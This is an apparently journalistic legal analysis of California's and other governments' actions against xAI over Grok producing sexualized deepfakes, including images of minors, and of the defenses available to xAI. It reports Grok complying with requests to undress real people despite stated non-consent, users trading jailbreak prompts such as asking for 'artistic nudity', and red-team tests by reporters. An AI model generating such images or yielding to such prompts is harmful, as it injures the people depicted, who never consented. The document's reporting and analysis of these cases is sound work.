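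Penal Code § 647(j)(4) makes it a misdemeanor to distribute certain intimate images, including realistic fakes. It applies only if the distributor knew or should have known that the image would cause serious emotional distress, and the person depicted suffers that distress. Its definition of an intimate body part includes one that is "clearly visible through clothing". Arizona's statute has no such wording, so a picture of a woman in transparent tape would be easier to prosecute in California.

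If the image is fake, it must also be one that a reasonable person would believe is authentic, so a request visible above the picture would help the defense, as it would under Arizona's HB 2394. California's civil section doesn't have this requirement.

California's unfair-competition law, Business and Professions Code § 17200, prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, including one that is unlawful under another statute. Bonta could therefore base a civil case on violations of the criminal laws without waiting for a prosecutor to charge xAI. He would still have to prove the elements of those laws, including any knowledge they require, but only to the civil standard of proof. A court can impose a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation.

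This law also covers business practices that involve no sale or advertisement, so Bonta has less need than Mayes to show that people who used Grok for free were buying something.

### What xAI restricted, and when

The restrictions are confusing because they differed across the @Grok account, the Grok tab on X, and Grok's own website and app. The "edit image" button on X sends users to Grok's website, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). A rule that covered only Grok on X could therefore miss edits that began on X.

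The two companies told the Canadian regulator, which investigated them under the country's privacy law, that they learned of the problem on December 28 and immediately began searching for offending pictures. They also told a Dutch court that they had strengthened the safeguards for children around January 4.

The best-known early restriction allowed only paying X subscribers to get images by tagging @Grok, starting on January 8 according to the companies or January 9 according to others. Subscribers are less anonymous because the company has their payment details. But the feature could still undress people, as Futurism noted, and Grok's website was still making graphic images for free.

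xAI also told the Canadian regulator that on January 8 it had blocked @Grok from making sexualized fakes of identifiable people. There is some support for this. AI Forensics found that the share of @Grok's images showing people in minimal attire had already dropped below 10% by January 13–14. A paywall should reduce the number of images, but it wouldn't necessarily change what they show. Unless paying users wanted very different pictures, xAI had probably changed its filters too.

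On the evening of January 14, hours after Bonta announced his investigation, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that the block also applied to paying subscribers. It was the broadest restriction so far on the account's output, but as announced it covered only the @Grok account.

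In the same statement, X said it would block all users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", both through @Grok and in the Grok tab. X did not name the jurisdictions. An ordinary bikini picture of an adult is probably legal under Arizona's § 13-1425 and the California laws on sexual images that Bonta cited, so X could have left both states out of the block.

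A location limit also depends on where the user is, so a man in a place without a ban could still make a picture of a woman who lives in a place with one.

The companies later described these safeguards differently. The table compares the January announcement with a March letter from their lawyers, quoted in the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), and with what xAI told the Canadian regulator.

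| Way of using Grok | X's announcement on January 14 | Lawyers' letter of March 6 | xAI's account to the Canadian regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| @Grok account | Edits into revealing clothing blocked for everyone | Safeguards in place by January 20 | Blocked from January 8 |
| Grok tab on X | Blocked only where illegal | Safeguards in place by January 20 | Blocked from January 14 |
| Grok's website | Not covered | Safeguards in place by January 20 | Blocked from January 14 |
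| Grok's phone app | Not covered | Not mentioned | Blocked from January 14 |

The March letter is compatible with earlier dates, because the lawyers wrote "as of at least" January 20. The January announcement is harder to reconcile with the account given to Canada. If xAI had blocked these images everywhere on January 14, it is odd that X announced a weaker rule for the Grok tab that evening. The Amsterdam court also found it unclear why the measures seemed to leave out the app. Whether xAI described its fixes accurately is now an issue in the consumer-protection lawsuits.

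By June, xAI had told the Canadian regulator about further changes. It had stopped free users from making images or videos in the Imagine section of Grok's website and app, and limited how much they could make in the chat section. It also said it had improved its detection of minors and of requests to remove clothing. Subscribers could still use the tools, so preventing misuse by them depended entirely on how well the filters worked.

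### Tests by journalists

*The Guardian* tested Grok almost immediately after the announcement. It reported on January 16, in an article the Amsterdam court quotes, that it had used Grok to turn photos of fully clothed women into short videos of them stripping down to bikinis. It could also post the videos publicly on X, where other users could see them within seconds. The article shows that Grok's safeguards could still fail after the announcement, but not how often they did.

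Reuters carried out a larger test, described in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and one another. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often telling Grok that the person had not agreed. These warnings gave Grok a clear reason to refuse, and using the reporters' own photos avoided making victims of strangers.

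| | January 14–16 | January 27–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualized images produced | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the 45 successful cases in the first round, the reporters had told Grok that the person was especially vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. Reuters could not determine why the rate was lower in the second round. With so few requests, the difference could be due to chance.

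Reporters chose the requests to probe Grok's limits, so the percentages don't show how often it complied with ordinary users. But ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests every time, so xAI can't easily argue that the technology made refusal impossible.

Reuters did not ask Grok for full nudity or explicit sexual acts, and Grok did not produce them. Leaving out such requests was a sensible precaution, but it limits what the test can show about whether Grok meets California's demands. Grok could fail the test on two-thirds of these requests and still comply with the letter, because a picture can be sexualized and humiliating without being explicit.

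Euronews got a different result on January 20, when it asked Grok for a sexual image and received a refusal stating that xAI had blocked such content. One refusal proves very little, and Grok's description of its safeguards isn't strong evidence either, since a chatbot can be wrong about how its filters work.

### Tests of the website and app

The evidence from Grok's own website and app is harder to date. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that AI Forensics reviewed the 2,000 mostly sexual conversations on January 19, but some may predate the restrictions. Much of the material may also have shown invented adults, which xAI allows. The clips of apparent minors, which AI Forensics was still finding on January 19, are more troubling.

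In March, Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse, tested Grok for a lawsuit against xAI and X. On March 6, the companies' lawyers had written that they "categorically reject" any suggestion that Grok still allowed nonconsensual intimate images of real people. Three days later, Offlimits used a photo of a real man to generate a video of him undressing. Grok did not check whether he had agreed. The foundation said it could still make illegal images with free and paid accounts.

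The companies told the Amsterdam District Court that their safeguards made it impossible to generate CSAM, but also that no one could guarantee complete compliance. The judge noted the contradiction. One video was enough to cast doubt on a categorical denial, though it can't establish a failure rate. The companies had not shown that their measures worked.

On March 26, the court ordered them to stop. Offlimits (2026) puts the penalty at €100,000 for each day of noncompliance, up to €10 million. The ban on undressing protects people who live in the Netherlands, but Offlimits argues that it effectively applies worldwide because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photo lives. The interim ruling rests on European privacy law and Dutch law and does not bind American courts. Still, Offlimits obtained an enforceable order five weeks after applying, and Bonta's letter could not provide one.

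### What the companies could show regulators

xAI is better placed than any outsider to measure how often Grok fails. It could run thousands of test requests after each update and count how many get through. In Canada, the companies had a good opportunity to present such figures.

X Corp. told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada in March that its actions had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. It did not give the starting number, so it is unclear how many violations remained. xAI supplied no figures on how well its measures worked on Grok's own website and app.

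The regulator concluded in June that the companies had added layers of safeguards but had not shown that they worked. It had recommended that xAI suspend Grok Imagine on all its products until it could show that they did. The companies refused, saying a suspension was not warranted, but agreed to yearly audits by an independent third party. Those audits could be more useful than another round of journalists' tests, particularly if auditors can see both the requests Grok refuses and those it fulfills.

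According to the Canadian findings, xAI had recognized in a privacy assessment before the scandal that someone could use its AI to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. It rated the periodic generation of sexualized deepfakes as a "low" risk because of its safeguards. It did not assess @Grok separately because it considered the account just another way for users to reach existing features.

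That reasoning overlooked the public thread, which made the pictures so damaging. Bonta could use the assessment to argue that xAI foresaw the abuse and was reckless about it, while xAI could use it to show that it considered the danger and honestly believed it was under control. The argument would then depend on what tests, if any, supported the "low" rating.

### Where California's investigation stands

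In late January, California said it had reason to believe, subject to verification, that the violations had stopped. That statement and the Reuters test results could both be accurate, because California was concerned with explicit images and CSAM, and Reuters had asked for neither. AI Forensics' findings from Grok's website and app cast more doubt on the statement, but AI Forensics published them before California made it and did not establish when users had made all of the material.

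In mid-February, Bonta was in discussions with xAI and still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. He said the company had deflected responsibility and still allowed paying subscribers to generate some sexualized content. He also said better safeguards would not excuse what xAI had already done.

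That position is legally sound because civil penalties can punish past violations even if an injunction is no longer needed. It also means the many tests since January 14 may matter less to California's case than xAI's records from the two weeks before. The tests would be most useful if Bonta sought a court order about Grok's current design.

Digital Policy Alert lists the case as under investigation, and its most recent entry for the case is the January 16 letter. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that California had sued xAI, settled with it or closed the investigation. As in Arizona, the state may have done a lot of work out of public view, or very little.

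Bonta has shown he is willing to sue an AI company. On November 15, he took OpenAI to court, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Eight days later, Virginia and Oregon sued over Grok, and the Oregon Department of Justice said the two states were seeking "significant new protections". By December 1, New Mexico had filed a suit that also names Musk personally, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). California had acted before all three states but was still investigating.

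## The consumer-protection lawsuits by Baltimore, Virginia and Oregon

Baltimore sued xAI under a city ordinance eight months before any state did. All three lawsuits accuse the companies of telling customers that they banned sexual images of people who had not consented, while Grok was making and posting such images.

### Baltimore's suit

Baltimore filed its suit in the Circuit Court for Baltimore City on March 24, 2026. The city has about 568,000 people, and its lawyers said it was the largest city to sue xAI over deepfakes, according to Insurance Journal's *Baltimore Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual ‘Deepfakes’* (2026). The defendants are X Corp., SpaceX and the two x.AI companies. DiCello Levitt, a private law firm, is working on the case with the city's law department, according to the firm's announcement, *City of Baltimore Sues Over Grok AI’s Role* (2026).

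The ordinance takes its definition of unfair, abusive or deceptive trade practices from Maryland's consumer-protection statute. Under that definition, a statement can be deceptive if it has the "capacity" or "tendency" to mislead consumers. As in Arizona, the plaintiff does not have to show that anyone was misled or harmed.

The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) makes a single legal claim but lists eight practices under it, from designing an editor that undresses people to announcing safeguards that users could easily get around. The city could still win if it failed to prove several of these practices.

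The complaint also contains some careless mistakes. It places the 3 million sexualized images in the eleven days after Musk posted the picture of himself in a bikini, but the estimate covers a period that starts two days before his post. It also says the *New York Times* estimate of 1.8 million images covers women, men and children, although the newspaper counted only women. The date error matters more because the city blames Musk's post for much of the surge.

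The companies were still fighting the case in November. It was one of at least 16 similar cases against them in federal and state courts, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk's AI hauled into court over sexual deepfakes* (2026). No ruling on Baltimore's claims had been reported by early December.

### The suits by Virginia and Oregon

Virginia and Oregon filed separate but coordinated suits on November 23, 2026. Virginia sued in Richmond City Circuit Court, which had not set a hearing when Willis (2026) reported on the case in *Virginia sues SpaceX, Grok for AI-generated, nonconsensual sexualized images*. Oregon sued in Multnomah County Circuit Court in Portland under the state's Unlawful Trade Practices Act, according to Focal News' *Oregon AG Dan Rayfield Sues SpaceX Over Grok AI's Explicit Deepfakes* (2026). That article gives the wrong year for Grok's launch, so its other details may also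 be wrong.

Virginia's and Oregon's suits were the first by US states over Grok's images, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both states hired the law firm of Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, which may help explain why the cases are so similar. The company had told investors in an October securities filing that Virginia was considering legal action.

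Raw Story, relying on Politico, reports that the states accuse the companies of violating laws against CSAM as well as state consumer-protection statutes. The CSAM accusation may not be a separate legal claim, because a state can cite a criminal law just to show how serious the conduct was.

Jones told Politico that attorneys general had to step in because Congress "has refused to act". This leaves out the Take It Down Act, although that law gives Jones no power over X. He also said he hoped other attorneys general would follow, and New Mexico had done so by December 1. By then, there were no reports that the companies had formally answered the Virginia or Oregon lawsuits.

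Both complaints rely heavily on investigative journalism, as Rankin notes. This reporting was enough to start the cases, but the states will probably need internal records to prove what the companies knew. In a lawsuit, the states have the right to demand those records, and the companies can contest each demand before a judge.

### Assurances about safety

X says in its rules that it has "zero tolerance for any forms of child sexual exploitation" and allows adult nudity only if the people shown agreed to its production and distribution. xAI's acceptable-use policy bans depicting real people "in a pornographic manner". According to the City of Baltimore, these rules were still in effect on January 30, 2026, weeks after Grok publicly generated images that violated them.

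Baltimore argues that even if these are only rules for users, the companies "themselves" violated them through Grok, because their chatbot made the pictures and posted them from its own account. A customer who reads that X bans such pictures may expect some users to ignore the ban, but would not expect X's own chatbot to do so.

Some of the city's other examples are weaker. In January 2024, Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, told a Senate committee in writing that X's ban on nonconsensual nudity covered digitally altered images. Her testimony is good evidence that X meant its rules to include fakes. But she gave it almost two years before the surge, so the city would find it hard to prove that her statement was false at the time.

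The city also quotes a web page stating that spicy mode "does not support uploading photos of real people". This promise seems specific enough for a court to test, but the page is at a different address from xAI's published policies, and the companies may not be responsible for it if someone else runs that site. The statement may also have been true, since consumer groups found in August 2025 that xAI did not offer the spicy setting for uploaded photos of real people.

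Virginia accuses the companies of "misrepresenting that they implemented and enforced safeguards to protect consumers from exposure" to sexualized images. According to Rankin, its complaint also challenges X's January statements about stopping edits that put real people in revealing clothes. The state calls those statements "false, deceptive or misleading" because users could still make such pictures in Grok's app and on its website.

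X would argue that its January 14 announcement stopped such edits only by the Grok account on X and did not mention the app. That is accurate, but many readers probably took the news to mean that Grok no longer undressed people. The January statements also help the state show willfulness, because the companies made them after the scandal had become public. But they came too late to have misled anyone during the worst of the surge, so Virginia needs the older rules and assurances for that period.

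### Releasing Grok without standard safeguards

Baltimore also accuses the companies of unfair practices, "independently of deception". It argues that people can't reasonably avoid the harm, because Grok can make a picture of someone who doesn't use it and doesn't know about the picture. For the legal test, the city cites a 1980 Federal Trade Commission policy statement that considers both injury to consumers and established public policy. In 1994, Congress barred the agency from using public policy as the main basis for calling a practice unfair, so the city would do better to emphasize injury.

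Virginia's consumer-protection statute mostly lists fraudulent practices and has no general ban on unfair ones, so the state's allegations about Grok's design are probably most useful as evidence that the companies knew their assurances were untrue.

Focal News reports that Oregon's lawyers describe "material defects" in Grok. Oregon law requires a seller delivering a product to disclose any material defect it knows about. Under the state's theory, an image editor that undresses strangers is defective, and xAI broke the law by supplying it without a warning. xAI might respond that the tool did what its users asked. The state would then have to explain why a customer who wanted an ordinary photo editor, or just a social network, should have been told about the danger.

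The most specific evidence about Grok's design comes from its system instructions, the text xAI gives the chatbot to guide how it handles users' requests. Virginia alleges that in the instructions xAI has published, which are only some of them, the company told Grok to "assume good intent", said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean someone is underage, and put few restrictions on sexual content.

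Some of this has an innocent explanation, since people often call adult women "girls" and a chatbot that treats every ambiguous request as criminal would be irritating to use. But assuming good intent is much riskier when the request involves a stranger's photo, because Grok can't verify that the person has agreed. xAI chose the instructions deliberately, so they are better evidence about design than the number of pictures. Virginia would still have to show that the instructions applied to image editing during the surge, and what other filters xAI used alongside them.

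Publishing the instructions also makes it harder to accuse xAI of hiding them. But few customers would have looked them up, and a published instruction doesn't correct a misleading assurance made elsewhere.

Virginia says that most major AI developers, unlike xAI, designed their products to prevent sexualized images. This is consistent with the Reuters tests, in which three rival chatbots refused requests that Grok often fulfilled. Baltimore cites two rankings, though neither shows how easily Grok would undress someone in a photo. SpeechMap.AI found Grok the most permissive language model it had tested, and SaferAI, a nonprofit, placed xAI last among its peers for the maturity of its risk management.

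Both governments also cite "jailbreaks", prompts that users write to get around a chatbot's limits. Baltimore mentions Reddit users who recommended asking for "artistic nudity". Virginia alleges that the companies did not promptly fix the problem even though people were trading such prompts openly. No filter stops every jailbreak, so how quickly the companies responded matters more than whether some prompts worked.

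### Profit and the paywall

Virginia alleges that Musk and his colleagues "saw a market opportunity for more profits" in sexual content, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). The state also alleges that Grok was behind its competitors and that the company removed industry-standard safeguards to win tens of millions of new users.

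xAI's marketing of spicy mode supports that account of its motive. The company had also promoted Grok from the start as willing to "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". Although that slogan was about questions rather than altered photos, it shows that xAI saw permissiveness as a selling point.

Virginia says that limiting Grok's image replies on X to paying subscribers did not stop the images and "simply made that generation profitable". Baltimore says that from about January 8, users without a subscription who asked Grok to put a woman in revealing clothing got a message that they could "subscribe to unlock these features", with a link to buy X Premium.

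That message is awkward for xAI because it offered a subscription to someone who had just asked for an abusive picture. But it may have been an automatic response to every image request, and it doesn't show that Grok would have made the picture for a subscriber. xAI told the Canadian regulator that, on the same day, it had blocked the Grok account from making sexualized fakes of identifiable people. If that block worked, the company was not selling such pictures through Grok's replies. Even going by X's January 14 announcement, subscribers could buy access to them there for only about six days. The states would have to show that the filters often failed, or look to subscriptions for Grok's app and website.

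The payments matter because they make it clearer that the companies sold Grok, and whether a company sold something is also a central question under Arizona's statute. They also matter because a court can order a company to give up money it gained unlawfully, though profiting from a product is not by itself deceptive or unfair.

### People in the pictures who never used Grok

The person Grok's images hurt most was usually the one pictured, who had not been deceived into buying anything and may have had no dealings with xAI. Baltimore, Virginia and Oregon address this problem in their lawsuits by focusing on account holders, including the much larger number who never appeared in an image.

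The City of Baltimore says X's users were harmed because they came across sexual images that the company had said it prohibited, and because any photo they posted of themselves or their children could be used to make more. The city argues that users reasonably expected X not to "harass its own customers" with deepfakes.

Virginia Attorney General Jones's office similarly presents its case as one for "millions of Virginians" with X accounts whom it says the company misled about the safety of their data and images (*Recent Press Releases*, 2026). Oregon points out that hundreds of thousands of its residents have X accounts and that residents have downloaded Grok's app hundreds of thousands of times, according to Focal News.

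This approach works better for some people than for others:

| Person | Her connection with the companies | How a consumer case can include her |
|---|---|---|
| An X user whose posted photo Grok undresses | A customer and a victim | The company misled her about the safety of her photos |
| An X user who only sees the pictures | A customer | The company exposed her to content it said it banned |
| A woman without an account whose colleague uploads her photo to Grok's app | None | Mainly as evidence of what the product did |

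The third woman may have suffered more than the second, but her case fits these laws least well. A court order that improved Grok would help protect her in the future, but she would get nothing from refunds or civil penalties.

xAI can also question how much the ordinary account holders lost. People come across offensive posts on every social network, and anyone could already copy a photo from X and alter it with other software. The plaintiffs' best answer is that X put the editing tool next to the photo and let strangers post the result underneath, which greatly increased a risk that had been small for most users.

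Virginia also alleges that the defendants gained "data collected from consumers" as well as revenue, according to Willis. This offers an answer to the objection that people with free accounts bought nothing.

Virginia has made similar arguments before. In its case against Meta, whose social networks are also free to join, the state called the company a "supplier" of goods or services in "consumer transactions" and said that individual consumers had suffered losses. Excerpts from the case appear in HackerNoon's *Virginia Attorney General Targets Meta for Consumer Protection Violations*.

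In October 2025, the same Richmond court refused to dismiss a similar suit by Virginia against TikTok. It found that the state had alleged enough violations of the consumer-protection act to proceed on every count, according to the Virginia Attorney General's *Richmond City Circuit Court Rejects TikTok’s Request to Dismiss Case*. It also rejected TikTok's Section 230 and free-speech defenses. The decision is encouraging for Virginia, but it concerned only whether the allegations were sufficient. The state still had to prove them, and another judge of the court could rule differently on Grok.

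### What counts as one violation

Virginia is asking for up to $2,500 for each willful violation and intends to prove the number of violations at trial. As in Arizona, the total penalty depends mostly on what a court counts as one violation.

If the state proves that the companies made ten misleading statements, and each counts as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $25,000, a negligible amount for xAI.

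If each misled user is one violation, the maximum penalty is in the billions. Baltimore estimates its number of local X accounts by starting with 103.96 million American users in February 2025, about 31% of the country's population, and assuming that its residents use X at the same rate. The city's inputs give about 174,000 accounts, slightly fewer than the 175,000 to 180,000 it claims. The same method gives a rough estimate of 2.7 million accounts for Virginia, which has about 8.8 million people.

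Nobody has published how many of the 3 million sexualized images are connected with Virginia. The state's 2.7 million accounts are about 0.5% of the 520 million people who used Grok or X each month at the end of 2025. If Virginia accounted for the same share of the images, its total would be about 15,500.

| One violation is | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A misleading statement | 10 (hypothetical) | $25,000 |
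| A Virginian with an X account | About 2.7 million | About $6.7 billion |
| A sexualized image, using Virginia's estimated share | About 15,500 | About $39 million |
| A sexualized image of a child, using the same share | About 120 | About $300,000 |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. Some account holders never read X's rules or saw a Grok image, and some accounts were probably inactive. The image estimate also includes ordinary swimwear pictures and pictures of invented people.

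Counting violations by user fits Virginia's law better than counting them by image. The state says xAI misled millions of account holders. The images did the damage, but a picture of a woman in a bikini is not in itself a misleading statement to a consumer. xAI would presumably argue that a rule published once is one statement, however many people could read it.

A judge could also choose something in between, such as counting only people who subscribed or posted photos after a misleading assurance. The companies' records might identify them. Even if the count is very high, a court can impose less than the maximum of $2,500 per violation. Virginia would also have to show that the violations were willful, which should be easier for statements made in mid-January than for rules the companies wrote before the surge.

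Baltimore is seeking the maximum penalty for each violation of its ordinance, but it does not give an amount or propose a way to count violations. If the court counted them by user, the city's figure for local accounts would be the obvious starting point.

### Court orders and disgorgement

All three governments want to change what the companies do in future. Virginia has asked the court for an injunction against further violations of its consumer-protection act. If the case is only about deception, xAI might be able to comply by describing its safeguards more honestly without improving them much. The Oregon Department of Justice refers to "significant new protections", which suggests that the states want better safeguards as well as more honest descriptions.

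Baltimore asks directly for changes to the product, but its request is garbled. It wants the companies to "reform their exploitative platform design feature restrictions", although it presumably wants the restrictions strengthened. A judge would need a clearer request, such as regular testing by outsiders and a ban on editing images of identifiable people to make them more revealing. xAI must be able to tell what an order requires, because a court can punish it for disobeying.

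A court can order disgorgement even if no customer can prove a loss. Virginia wants the defendants to surrender "ill-gotten gains". Oregon asks for any profits from the tool, according to *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X* (Nanguneri, 2026). Baltimore also seeks disgorgement and restitution, although its final list of requests mentions neither, only "other relief" that may be appropriate.

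A court would have to decide which money came from the violations. The subscription link in Grok's replies may be a good place to start, because the company's records could show how many people clicked it, bought X Premium and then made sexualized images. Oregon's request could yield less money than it appears to if the tool cost more to run than it earned.

### xAI's reply

In the statement Rankin reports, xAI called sexual content involving minors, whether real or AI-generated, "abhorrent". It said that such content and explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place on X or in Grok.

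In the rest of the statement, the company blamed "bad actors" for misusing the image and video tool. It said that it had promptly tightened its protections, that it acts against offenders' accounts and notifies law enforcement, and that it would keep working with the authorities so that offenders face prosecution.

The company has used much the same defense in the other cases, calling its existing protections sufficient and blaming the people who evaded them. According to Raw Story, it has also sued at least four men already charged with making CSAM with Grok.

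The reply does not address the accusation that the companies misled their customers. The claim to have acted "promptly" is also debatable. The company says it learned of the problem on December 28, but it did not limit Grok's image replies to subscribers until about January 8. Eleven days is slow for switching off a feature that is producing thousands of sexualized pictures of strangers every hour, even if it may be fast for rebuilding a filter.

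xAI's lawsuits against users help it answer Virginia's accusation that it falsely claimed to enforce its safeguards, because suing offenders is a form of enforcement. But those suits concern people who already faced criminal charges. To rebut the accusation, xAI would need to show what it did about the much larger number of users who made sexualized pictures of adults and never came to prosecutors' attention.

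## xAI's legal defenses: Section 230, free speech and federal preemption

By blaming "bad actors" for Grok's pictures, xAI is also preparing a legal defense. If users made the pictures, xAI can argue that federal law protects it from liability for them and that state restrictions on Grok limit users' expression. It can also argue that regulating AI is the federal government's job. As of early December 2026, no court appeared to have issued a reasoned decision on whether any of these arguments protects xAI over Grok's images. The best indications of how courts might rule come from similar cases and from two lawsuits xAI brought against states.

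### Who made the picture under Section 230

Section 230 is a 1996 federal law that shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others. Courts may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". The law defines such a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A company that is partly responsible for creating a picture therefore can't use Section 230 to avoid liability for it, even if someone else is also responsible.

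Courts read "in part" more narrowly than its literal meaning, which might include a website that merely resizes a photo. In a 2008 case about the roommate-matching site Roommates.com, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes Arizona, California and Oregon, held that a service helps develop content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The site had required subscribers to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and allegedly used the answers to discriminate in housing. It lost its protection for those questions but kept it for a blank box where people could write what they liked.

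Suppose a man replies to a woman's photo on X and asks Grok to undress her. The photo is hers and the idea is his, but Grok generates the naked body that makes the picture unlawful. On this view, xAI contributed materially. The company would reply that Grok is a neutral tool that carries out instructions. Its complaint, as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), describes Grok's output as "images and videos that users create". The tool comparison fits traditional editing software better, because the man would have to paint or paste in the body himself.

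The strength of xAI's defense could depend on what the user asked Grok to do. xAI would have great difficulty defending the topless videos of Taylor Swift, because the journalist who made them hadn't asked for nudity. It would have a good defense if a user uploaded a photo that was already nude and asked Grok only to brighten it. Most of the January pictures fall between these two cases, probably closer to the Swift videos, because users wrote a few words and Grok produced everything objectionable in the pictures.

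X Corp. is in a stronger position as the host. If a user saves one of Grok's pictures and posts it from his own account, Section 230 probably protects X Corp. against state claims over that post. That is true even if the company ignored the victim's complaint, because courts have held since the 1990s that notice doesn't end the protection. (The removal duty in the Take It Down Act is a separate federal obligation.)

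Pictures that the @Grok account posted are harder to classify. X Corp. could argue, as it could under Arizona's § 13-1425, that xAI and the user provided all the content. The Section 230 test depends on what each company contributed, so X's "edit image" button may matter more than the companies' common ownership.

### Rulings in private suits

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January 2026 over sexual deepfakes of her. She argues that Grok is unreasonably dangerous as designed, and that Section 230 doesn't apply because xAI itself created the material. xAI promptly sued her in Texas. In August it was still asking the Texas court to let that case proceed, arguing that she had broken its terms of service by suing in New York, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

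A group of women who brought a proposed class action in California have won two procedural rulings, neither of which decides who created the images. On July 30, a federal judge let them remain anonymous because they had reasonable fears of harm and retaliation (Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). On September 28, the court refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

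Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March, alleging that Grok had turned their photos into CSAM. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) identified the case as a possible test of Section 230. Minnesota's lawyers also list suits by two Arkansas families and a British member of Parliament. By early December, no Section 230 decision had been reported in any of these cases.

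Courts have gone a little further in cases about other AI products. In *Bouck*, a federal trial judge let claims proceed on the theory that a social media platform's generative AI tools can make the platform a "creator" of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that the judge was accepting the plaintiffs' allegations as true, as judges do at that stage, and that the decision doesn't bind other courts. If the theory survives, it should apply easily to Grok, because Grok generates the finished picture.

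In July 2026, another judge let a defamation suit against Google over its AI's statements proceed, but left several novel questions for later (Claims Journal (2026)). The Supreme Court also hasn't decided whether Section 230 protects material an AI generates. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that it might not at a 2023 hearing in a case about video recommendations.

### Section 230 and the companies' own promises

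A deception claim raises a different question under Section 230, because the state is suing over what the company said about its product. The Ninth Circuit accepted this distinction in a 2024 case against Yolo, an anonymous messaging app that had promised to unmask and ban users who harassed others. The plaintiffs said it almost never did. The court let their misrepresentation claims proceed but held that Section 230 barred the claims about the app's design.

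A year later, the same court rejected a claim against the dating app Grindr. The plaintiff relied on a statement that Grindr was designed to create a safe and secure environment. The court considered this a general description of how the company moderated content, not a specific promise, so Section 230 applied.

The exact wording of X's assurances therefore matters. "Zero tolerance" for child exploitation is closer to Grindr's statement, while X's January 14 announcement that it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing is closer to Yolo's, because someone could check whether it was true. A state that relied only on the older rules would have a weaker answer to a Section 230 defense.

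Adding consumer-protection claims to a complaint doesn't by itself defeat a Section 230 or First Amendment defense. In December 2025, a federal judge dismissed a case over the tools that Google and TikTok give users to report harmful videos, finding that Section 230 and the First Amendment protected the tools (Hughes (2025), in *Case alleging Google, TikTok used faulty moderation tools dismissed by US judge*). The plaintiffs had included misrepresentation and state consumer-protection claims, according to King & Spalding, which represented TikTok. But two months earlier, the Richmond court that hears Virginia's cases had rejected TikTok's Section 230 defense.

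All of these companies hosted material that other people had written or filmed. The states' best argument is that xAI created Grok's pictures itself. If it did, Section 230 would not bar claims about Grok's design either, and the distinction between specific and vague promises would matter only for proving deception.

### Free speech and images of children

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment allows states to ban sexual images of real children even if the images are not legally obscene, mainly because making them involves abusing a child. A 1996 federal law also banned pictures that merely "appear to be" of a minor, but the Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002).

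The Court reasoned that a picture made without any child records no crime and creates no victim. The ban could also have covered serious films in which young-looking adults play teenagers. The government argued that pedophiles might use virtual images to seduce children, and that realistic fakes would make it harder to convict people who possessed real images. The Court replied that the government may not suppress lawful speech merely because it resembles unlawful speech.

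The decision left two ways to prosecute. A state can still ban obscene material, which appeals to a prurient interest, is patently offensive and lacks serious value. The Court also didn't rule on "morphed" images, made by altering innocent pictures of real children, but it noted that they affect those children's interests. Federal appeals courts have since generally upheld bans on morphed images.

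Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower ban on computer images "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor, and Arizona adopted the same word in 2025. This wording excludes cartoons and obvious fakes. It also makes a law easier to defend, because investigators can't readily tell a convincing AI picture from a photograph of abuse. But a realistic picture of an invented child still depicts no real victim, and the Supreme Court hasn't decided whether the narrower wording solves the problem it identified in 2002.

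A prosecution over a real classmate's photo that Grok altered into CSAM is fairly safe from a free-speech challenge. But a prosecution over a video of an imaginary teenager made with Grok's app would be open to a challenge under *Ashcroft*, unless the prosecutor could also show that the video was obscene.

The government's power to punish obscenity has limits. In February 2025, the judge in the Wisconsin case against a man accused of making thousands of AI images of minors dismissed a charge of possessing obscene images at home, but left the charges of producing and distributing them in place. Prosecutors appealed the dismissal. A company that runs servers for millions of customers would struggle to rely on a right to private possession at home.

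### Images of adults, and deceptive advertising

Laws against nonconsensual intimate images (NCII) restrict images because of what they show, so courts usually ask whether the law serves a compelling interest and is narrow enough. Minnesota's supreme court upheld the state's law on real intimate images under this demanding test in 2020. Minnesota's lawyers now overstate that decision by citing it as proof that such images are "constitutionally unprotected".

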